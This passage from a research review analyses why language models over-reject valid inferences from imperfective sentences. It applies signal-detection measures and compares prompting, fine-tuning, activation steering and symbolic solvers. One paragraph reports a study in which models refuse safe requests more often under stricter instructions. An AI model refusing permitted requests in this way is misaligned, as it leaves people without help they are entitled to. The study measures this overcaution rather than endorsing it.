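Ma and Miyao's own measure, the awareness gap, depends on the model's threshold as well as on discrimination. For a given d′, the gap is largest when the threshold is midway between the groups and shrinks as the threshold moves in either direction. Qwen's gap rises from 0.44 to 0.63 with the rule and drops to 0.34 with step-by-step reasoning, but these changes don't necessarily mean that Qwen gained an understanding of events and then lost it.

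A strict threshold suits some tasks better than others. An inspector who uses maintenance logs to approve repaired cars might well prefer Qwen's step-by-step answers, because assuming that someone finished replacing the brakes is worse than checking again. Someone listing who took part in a race would prefer a more lenient threshold.

Llama, by contrast, became much better at separating the two groups with the rule prompt. Its d′ rose from 0 to about 2.5 while it accepted 99 of the 100 running items. Its threshold moved too, but a stricter threshold alone would have made it reject more running items as well.

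Llama behaves as if it registers endpoints but never learned how they affect entailment. Once the prompt included the reason the distinction mattered, Llama could apply it to most of the verbs, though it may have used a related cue, such as whether the verb has an object. Yi and GLM improved in the same way but by less. Over-completions fell from 98 to 80 for Yi and from 97 to 67 for GLM, and both models still accepted at least 98 running items.

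Ma and Miyao conclude from the mixed results of the rule prompt that the bias is not a misunderstanding of the task. This is plausible for Mistral, whose over-completions fell only from 97 to 94, but hard to defend for Llama, because an explanation removed more than half of its over-completions.

With the rule, Llama answered "False" to 19 of the 100 open building items, which it had never done before. It may have taken "does NOT imply completion" to mean that the carpenter failed to complete the gazebo. The correct label is "Unknown", but the d′ calculation counts these answers as successes because they are not "True", so d′ does not show this flaw in Llama's gain.

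### How much do these numbers assume?

The formulas assume that support for "True" follows bell curves with the same spread in both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equal-spread assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, including the version of Mistral-7B that Ma and Miyao used. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) as the threshold varies gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli's slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. If the spreads are unequal on the gazebo items too, a change of threshold alone could alter d′, which is another reason not to interpret the difference between 1.5 and 1.9. Such a change is unlikely to account for Llama's rise from 0 to 2.5.

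The threshold also reflects any preference for a particular answer word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether using a tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models whose threshold they could locate answered "Yes" too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question for 16 of the models, so that "No" meant the person should go ahead. Four were biased against the word "Yes" more than against the action, while the other 12 were still cautious about the action.

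Nobody has tried the same check on ImperfectiveNLI. It could easily be done, for instance by giving the model the hypothesis "The premise leaves open whether the athletes ran". A model that treats the premise as inconclusive should label that "True", while a model that is merely biased towards the label "Unknown" should not.

We should not treat the threshold as a fixed trait of a model, either. Gemma-2-9B affirmed nearly everything under the strict logician prompt, but it was one of the more hesitant models on a benchmark that Dong and colleagues used to test when models call a tool.

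The scenario column is the least reliable. If a model rejects all 100 items in both groups, the calculated d′ is 0, but with greedy decoding the model might still assign "True" a much higher probability for running than for building. The scenario prompt may have pushed both groups below the threshold for answering "True" without removing the difference between them.

### Did the prompts cause the rejections?

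Ma and Miyao attribute the over-rejection to the models' inability to adjust for the type of verb, but the wording of the prompts could also explain it.

The scenario prompt is reasonable for the gazebo, since the carpenter might run out of money, fall ill or lose interest. But there is no situation in which the athletes were running on the track and did not run on the track, and the model still has to supply exactly three, in a field named "possible_interruptions". If it does, perhaps by writing that an athlete pulled a muscle, it has three apparent counterexamples. One genuine counterexample is enough to rule out entailment, so "Unknown" is the right conclusion to draw from the list, but the model was wrong to accept that such a list could be written.

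A careful reasoner would object to the false presupposition in the request, and these models mostly did not, so they are partly at fault. But challenging a false presupposition is a different skill from distinguishing verbs like "run" from verbs like "build". Ma and Miyao partly concede that the prompt was also at fault when they say it "over-instructed" the models.

The step-by-step prompt has a subtler problem. Its question about an endpoint is the right one, and for running the answer is no. But the next question is whether the action was completed, and as Vendler pointed out about pushing a cart, it makes no sense to talk of finishing such an activity. A model that tries to answer anyway will probably find no mention of completion in the premise and conclude that the matter is open.

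The one piece of model reasoning that Ma and Miyao quote describes the athletes' running as ongoing "or at least not explicitly completed", and wrongly places the premise in the present tense. They attribute the rejections to models imagining interruptions to simple activities, but this example mentions no interruption.

Group B allows a rough test of that explanation, because its premises contain real interruptions, such as hail. If imagined interruptions made the models doubt that the athletes ran, real ones should make them at least as doubtful. For several models, the opposite happened:

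| Model and prompt | "True" when nothing interrupts the activity (D) | "True" when something does (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, step by step | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 37% | 80% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, step by step | 44% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step by step | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scenarios | 2% | 57% |
| GLM-4-9B, scenarios | 24% | 66% |

A likely reason is that hail ends the running, so the model can treat it as completed, whereas "The athletes were running on the track" leaves it going on indefinitely. If so, the models rejected "ran" because they took it to mean the running had finished. Llama is an exception with the step-by-step prompt, so imagined interruptions may still explain some of its answers.

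The step-by-step results also contradict the strong claim that models cannot adjust their doubt to the verb, since Qwen answered "True" 37 times about running and only three times about building. The claim fits the results from the scenario prompt better. With that prompt, the models other than DeepSeek answered "True" to an average of 9% of running items and 5% of building items (calculated here), though with so few "True" answers, a difference would be hard to see.

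Studies of other tasks suggest that instructions often move a model's threshold more than its discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). A hit was refusing an unsafe request, and a false alarm was refusing a safe one. They wrote the instructions at three levels of detail. In the most detailed version, they also told the model what to do when unsure, for example to refuse by default.

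| Instructions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a default for unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The models became steadily more willing to refuse (a lower c), but no better at identifying unsafe requests. The three proprietary models answered only about 30 requests each, so the pattern is better established for the ten open-weight ones. Refusing is a different task from judging entailment, but a similar explanation fits both. An instruction about what to do when in doubt doesn't help a model recognise a dangerous request, just as a demand for three failures doesn't help it recognise an activity. The rule prompt does contain the information needed to separate the groups, which may be why it produced real gains in several models.

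Models may also overreact to hints about how common something is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and told them what share came from each. Models trained only to predict text shifted their odds less than this information warranted, but most of those with further training as assistants shifted them too much. All seven of Ma and Miyao's models have had such further training. The scenario prompt's request for three ways to fail could work as a hint that failure is common, although the prompt gives no figures and nobody has tested this.

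Small changes to the prompts would settle much of the disagreement. The scenario prompt could ask for a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false "if there is one", and accept "none" as an answer. The step-by-step prompt could ask whether any of the action in the hypothesis must already have happened. Both should use the same output format as the strict logician prompt, which requires a single word, while the two existing prompts require structured data. If models still rejected the inference from "was running" to "ran" under neutral wording, Ma and Miyao's interpretation would be much more convincing.

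### Over-rejection in newer models

Newer and larger models also answer "Unknown" when the text gives the answer, even without being asked to imagine failures. The tests below show that over-rejection persists in other kinds of judgment, but none of them involves unfinished events, so they don't show that these models would doubt whether the athletes ran.

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 logic problems with the labels "True", "False" and "Unknown". The problems consisted of logical formulas, so expectations about carpenters could not affect the answers. When the premises determined the answer, GPT-5.2 still chose "Unknown" 41.5% of the time and Claude 72.6%, although the prompt told them to choose it only if both "True" and "False" remained possible. The models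 had to answer without reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues warn that the scores do not show the best either model can do.

The researchers also asked about the negation of each hypothesis. If a statement is true, its negation must be false, so a definite answer to one determines the answer to the other. Together with some follow-up questions, this reduced the unwarranted "Unknown" answers to 36.3% for GPT-5.2 and 53.3% for Claude. GPT-5.2 still recognised problems whose correct answer was "Unknown" as often as before (88.4%), which suggests that it became slightly better at telling them apart from the rest. Claude recognised fewer of these problems than before (69.6%, down from 81.2%), so at least part of its improvement came from a lower threshold for giving a definite answer.

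In an April 2026 experiment, *When Corrective Hints Hurt*, Qi, Xu and Li found a narrower but very regular form of over-rejection in GPT-5.4. They gave the model small databases with formal rules about categories. In one, a customer has spent 500, each customer can have only one spending figure, and VIP status requires more than 1,000. The customer therefore cannot be an active VIP, but GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" instead of "no".

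GPT-5.4 got 43.9% of 180 such questions right, and in 99 of its 101 errors it answered "unknown" when the rules entailed "no". The researchers had built the questions around an error they had already noticed, so these figures do not show how often GPT-5.4 makes that error in general. But it also made four errors on 18 separately written insurance and medical questions, and all four were of the same kind.

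They then tried to correct the model, with up to three follow-up messages per question:

| Follow-up message | Correct in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 43.9% |
| The answer is wrong, reconsider | 81.7% |
| The correct answer, with a reminder that missing facts are not negations | 67.2% |
| The correct answer only | 97.8% |

The 97.8% mostly measures whether GPT-5.4 accepts an answer it is given. The 81.7% is not good evidence of reasoning either, because only two answers remain once "unknown" is ruled out. The reminder is true and could help a student who confuses "not stated" with "false", but it did not apply here because the customer's spending was stated. Like the scenario prompt, it encouraged doubt about something the text had settled, and it made the correction much less effective. In 56 of the 59 remaining errors, GPT-5.4 still answered "unknown" after being told that the answer was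 "no". In some of those cases, it had concluded that the customer could not be a VIP but still gave the label "unknown".

Three other models did not make this error on a preliminary set of up to 38 questions. GLM-5 got all 38 right, Kimi-k2.5 got 36, and Minimax-2.7 got 29 of the 30 counted for it. Qi and colleagues did not control this comparison, since they ran the models with different default settings and accessed them through different protocols. The results are still some evidence that not all recent models over-reject inferences in this way.

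GPT-5.2 also often rejects true statements when there is no premise. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes took 235 claims from published articles on syntax, such as a generalisation about intransitive verbs in the Australian language Warlpiri, and paired each with a false counterpart. GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the false claims but also 48% of the true ones. The task was to judge truth rather than entailment, so the model may have rejected some true claims because it lacked the relevant knowledge. Linguists also dispute some claims of this kind.

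When the researchers presented the claims in lists of ten instead of one at a time, GPT-5.2 accepted more of the true claims (68.5%, up from 52%) but also more of the false ones (19.1%, up from 7.7%). Its overall accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.7%. Its d′ was 1.5 for single claims and 1.4 for lists, while its threshold fell from 0.7 to 0.2 (calculated here). The model had become more likely to call claims true, but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The list prompt also explicitly allowed for different theories of grammar, so the change may have come from that wording rather than from the list.

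## Does changing the model work better than changing the prompt?

Ma and Miyao conclude from their three prompts that prompting is not enough to fix over-completion. They did not test training the model further or altering its activations while it runs. No published study appears to have tried either method on unfinished events, so the evidence comes from studies of related errors, mainly with remembered facts and believable syllogisms.

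Like a prompt, a change to the model has to improve discrimination, not just move the threshold. If the model is trained, the improvement also has to hold for words and sentence structures that were not in the training data. Otherwise the model may just have memorised that *build* goes with "Unknown".

### Training on things that never happened

In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models on inferences where memory does not help. They aimed to reduce the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues had found.

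They first needed thousands of pairs of relations in which one entails the other, and they got these from news articles without any human labelling. A parser extracted relations between two things from a collection in which different outlets report the same events. Relations that keep turning up with the same people and places probably describe the same events, and a similarity score then estimates whether one entails the other. The result is an entailment graph, a network of rules such as:

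(person X, was assassinated in, location Y) ⊨ (person X, died in, location Y)

The researchers took 5,500 positive examples and made 5,500 negative ones by swapping in a different relation. They then replaced X and Y with random names of the right type. In one training item, the question is whether Steve Jobs died in London if he was assassinated there. The correct answer is "True", even though both statements are false and a model relying on memorized facts about Jobs would answer "False". Because the names are random, memorized facts about them don't help predict the label, so the model can only do well by learning how the two relations are connected.

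Cheng and colleagues measured the bias with McKenna and colleagues' random premises, which almost never entail the hypothesis. The bias score is the share of "True" answers for hypotheses the model has memorized, minus the share for other hypotheses. A model that never answered "True" would get a perfect score of 0, so a good score isn't enough to show that a remedy works.

The other three tests do include valid inferences. The first is the original set of items about named people and places. The second swaps in different names, but the inferences remain valid: "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris" entails "Elon Musk is a politician from Paris". The third, SNLI, consists of everyday sentences, mostly without names. For all three, Cheng and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which summarises how well a model ranks entailments above non-entailments across all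 thresholds. If a model became equally stricter about every item, its AUC would stay the same. On the items with names, guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Bias score, before → after training | AUC, original names | AUC, well-known names swapped in | AUC, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 → 7.6 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 61.0 → 68.9 | 85.1 → 85.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 → 13.0 | 69.8 → 72.8 | 60.0 → 72.3 | 85.5 → 85.6 |
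| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 → 6.0 | 66.9 → 73.7 | 59.1 → 71.0 | 87.5 → 86.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 → 8.3 | 77.4 → 77.5 | 69.6 → 76.7 | 90.0 → 89.9 |

The gains with swapped names are strong evidence of better discrimination. They were smaller for rare names, from 1 to 10 points, as we would expect if models remember less about obscure people. The SNLI results barely changed. Both standard Llama models got slightly worse, although Cheng and colleagues describe the results as modest improvements. When the researchers also replaced the nouns in SNLI ("an apple" became "a book"), all four models gained 2 or 3 points.

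Models trained on the same question format with scrambled relations scored close to chance, so familiarity with the format does not explain the gains. The larger model needed more data. With 2,000 training examples, Llama-3-8B's bias score fell from 23.1 to 14.0, while the 70B model's score barely changed.

A step-by-step prompt did worse than training. It lowered the bias score by 3 to 11 points but also lowered the AUC on the name items for every model. The AUC may slightly understate how well the prompt works, because it depends on how confident a model is in each answer. After writing out an argument, a model may be almost certain of its conclusion whether it is right or wrong, which leaves little difference in confidence by which to rank its answers.

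So the training works for new names. It is less clear whether it works for new relations, because Cheng and colleagues do not report removing the tests' relation pairs from the training data.

Training on examples from the entailment graph probably wouldn't help with the gazebo example, since the model has no memorized fact about whether an unnamed carpenter built one. It might even do harm. Newspapers report that a company is buying a rival and later that it bought the rival, so "is buying" and "bought" appear with the same pairs of names. If the parser kept the verb forms apart, the graph could easily contain the false rule that whoever was buying a company bought it. Training data for unfinished events would therefore need labels from linguists or ordinary speakers.

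### Pushing the activations in one direction

Activation steering leaves the model's parameters alone and adds a vector to its activations while it processes a prompt:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The vector *v* is usually the difference between two averages, and α sets how strongly to push and in which direction. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) aimed to make a model's judgments of validity depend less on whether the content is believable. Their *v* is the average activation on syllogisms the model judged correctly, minus the average on those it got wrong. They computed it from 2,400 syllogisms and tested it on another 2,400.

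Without worked examples in the prompt, steering helped six of the eight models. The smallest Llama's accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and its content effect fell from 44 points to 6. Gemma-2-9B's content effect fell from 8.5 points to 1.9, but its accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 83.3%.

No value of α helped the other two models. A negative α generally raised their accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α raised it on invalid ones, as we would expect if the vector mostly moved the threshold for answering "valid". Moving a badly placed threshold can raise overall accuracy without making a model better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, so the accuracy figures for the models that did improve aren't enough to show that they got better at this. The content effect as Valentino and colleagues define it isn't enough either, because half of it is the difference in accuracy between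 valid and invalid arguments.

The paper's second method chooses the direction separately for each syllogism. It finds the training examples with the most similar activations, takes a vote on whether those were valid, and pushes the model towards the matching answer. Of the two models that were hard to steer, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 78% to 93%, while Qwen2.5-3B stayed at 85%.

Llama's accuracy increases too much to dismiss, but the vote is a classifier that uses the correct labels of the training examples. In effect, the method uses a kind of probe to read validity from the model's activations, then makes the model give the probe's answer. The result supports the idea that a model's internal states can hold a distinction that its answers don't reflect, but it is weaker evidence that steering improves the model's own reasoning.

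The simpler vectors also transferred poorly to other reasoning tasks. Valentino and colleagues tried three steered models on two new tests. Two of the six scores rose, three fell and one didn't change. The largest change was a ten-point drop for Gemma-2-9B.

### Steering towards As and Bs

The most impressive steering results are from Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They paired each syllogism about flowers or dolphins with an abstract version ("All A are B"). Then they trained small networks to use a model's activations on the original to predict its activations on an abstract syllogism of the same validity. At test time, the model processes the syllogism twice. The networks make their predictions from the first pass, and the researchers blend these into several of the model's middle layers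 during the second.

They multiplied accuracy by 1 minus the belief gap, which is the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and believability agree and those where they conflict. A perfect score is 100. These are the English results for three models that they also compared with other remedies:

| Model | Unchanged | Step-by-step prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
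| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 98.6 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 88.1 | 96.1 |

(The steering scores average three splits of the data, while fine-tuning and prompting used one.)

Moving the threshold could not produce scores this high, because half of the syllogisms are valid and a model has to get nearly all of the valid and the invalid ones right to score above 95. Both ways of changing the model clearly worked better here than changing the prompt.

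The improvement also carried over to new words. Although the small networks were trained only on English, the average score across six models rose from 48 to 86 in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, it rose from 52 to 68.

Maraia and colleagues did not test whether the networks could handle new logical forms. Their dataset has only 24 forms, and they balanced their splits by validity without keeping any form out of training. Their training also pulled the predictions towards abstract syllogisms of the same validity and away from those of the opposite validity. The networks may therefore have learned which of the 24 forms are valid, which is useful, rather than a general ability to set content aside. Training on 18 forms and testing on the other six would show which they had learned.

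Bertolazzi and colleagues found a likely reason why steering affects belief bias. In the two models they examined most closely, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that separates "true" from "false" (cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6). Adding the truth direction could change a model's judgments of validity.

Researchers tried to separate models' judgments of validity from their judgments of truth by steering them with a vector for the difference between the two. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering reduced the content effect, the influence of an argument's believability on the model's judgments, from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many errors as before, but they were spread more evenly over believable and unbelievable arguments. Asking the same model to reason step by step, without steering, raised accuracy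 to 94.6% and reduced the content effect to about 0.10, so changing the prompt can improve accuracy more than changing the model. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%, about as much as step-by-step reasoning did.

Steering results also tend to overstate how well the method would work in use, because researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives this warning about its own scores. Valentino and colleagues picked the best α for each model and mention no separate data for choosing it, whereas Maraia and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set.

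### Leaving the logic to another program

A 2026 SemEval competition asked teams to judge syllogisms by their form, regardless of content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report a perfect combined score. Their system converts each syllogism into its traditional logical form and checks it against a table of the 24 valid forms, so the language model no longer judges validity.

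*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports a test of such a division of labour on syllogisms. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model translated each sentence into a logical formula, and a theorem prover decided whether the conclusion followed. This got 96% of validation items right, against 84% when the model judged the syllogisms directly. When the model was given the formulas and had to judge them without the prover, its accuracy was 79%. On syllogisms, then, this model was weaker at logic than at translation.

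In the gazebo example, any error would probably occur in the translation. If the model translates "was building a gazebo" as a formula meaning that a gazebo got built, the prover will derive that conclusion, because it works only from the formula. A correct translation has to mark the endpoint as not yet reached.

### An older proposal for "not"

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, wanted to build one piece of logic into the model's processing. A language model treats "not" as one more word whose vector mixes with the others. They proposed treating it as an operation on whatever falls within its scope:

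P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

Asher and Bhar's method calculates the probability of a negated sentence from the probability of the positive one. If a model gives "The carpenter built a gazebo" a probability of 0.9, then "The carpenter did not build a gazebo" gets 0.1, and the claim that both are true gets 0. The model therefore needs no training on negated sentences, which are comparatively rare. Asher and Bhar report accuracy gains of 13% on one entailment dataset and 91% on another.

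They also offer a proof that ordinary language models must make logical errors. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1. But the proof treats the probability that a model writes a sentence as the model's degree of belief in it. A model may be very unlikely to write "Two and two make four" at a given moment and still be nearly certain to answer "True" when asked about it.

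Since the rule applies to any sentence, it should work with unfamiliar words. But if the model wrongly gives the positive sentence a probability of 0.9, the negated one will be just as wrong. For a premise stating that the carpenter "never built it", the rule would force the probability that he built it to 0, however strong the prior. It would not affect the storm clause, which contains no negation.

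Two studies from 2026 have the same aim but use other methods. Yoon and colleagues use training to strengthen the effect that "not" already has inside the model, while Huang and colleagues use paired questions to impose the constraint from outside.

### The missing experiment

The experimenter could fine-tune a model on ImperfectiveNLI with the same five-way split of verbs as for a probe, testing it on each set of 40 unseen verbs in turn. Testing on only one set would leave just 20 items in each group, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way (calculated here, treating the verbs as a random sample). Computing time should not be an obstacle, since Cheng and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model in 21 hours on four graphics processors.

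New verbs are not enough, though, because the four groups follow a pattern that a trained model could pick up without understanding events. If there is no object, it could answer "True". If there is an object, it could answer "False" when the premise contains "but", and "Unknown" when it doesn't. The test therefore needs structures that break the pattern and that the model has not seen in training:

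| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Shortcut that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but it started to drizzle. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown | An object and "but" mean "False" |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, and he finished it on Friday. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | True | An object rules out "True" |
| A storm wrecked the half-built gazebo, and the carpenter gave up on it for good. | The carpenter built the gazebo. | False | Without "but", the answer is never "False" |
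| Anna was swimming across the lake. | Anna swam across the lake. | Unknown | No object means "True" |

The labels also need checking, because ten of the 21 validation errors that the UFAL-CUNI team examined were mistakes in the answer key.

The same split would work for steering, with the vector and its strength chosen on the training verbs alone. But the kind of vector Valentino and colleagues used requires examples the model gets right, and Llama-3.1-8B got only two of the 100 open telic items right with the strict logician prompt. The experimenter could collect correct answers with the rule prompt, or steer towards the model's activations on premises that state that the work may never have been finished.

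Training a model on random labels would be a useful control here, as it is for probes. If that model did as well on new verbs as one trained on the correct labels, the improvement would not come from learning about endpoints.

The results should give the share of "True", "False" and "Unknown" answers in all four groups before and after training, along with discrimination and threshold. If training made "True" answers rarer for the gazebo and equally rare for the athletes, it would have done no more than the scenario prompt did. For Llama-3.1-8B, training would have to do better than the rule prompt, which removed more than half of the model's over-completions without reducing its valid inferences.
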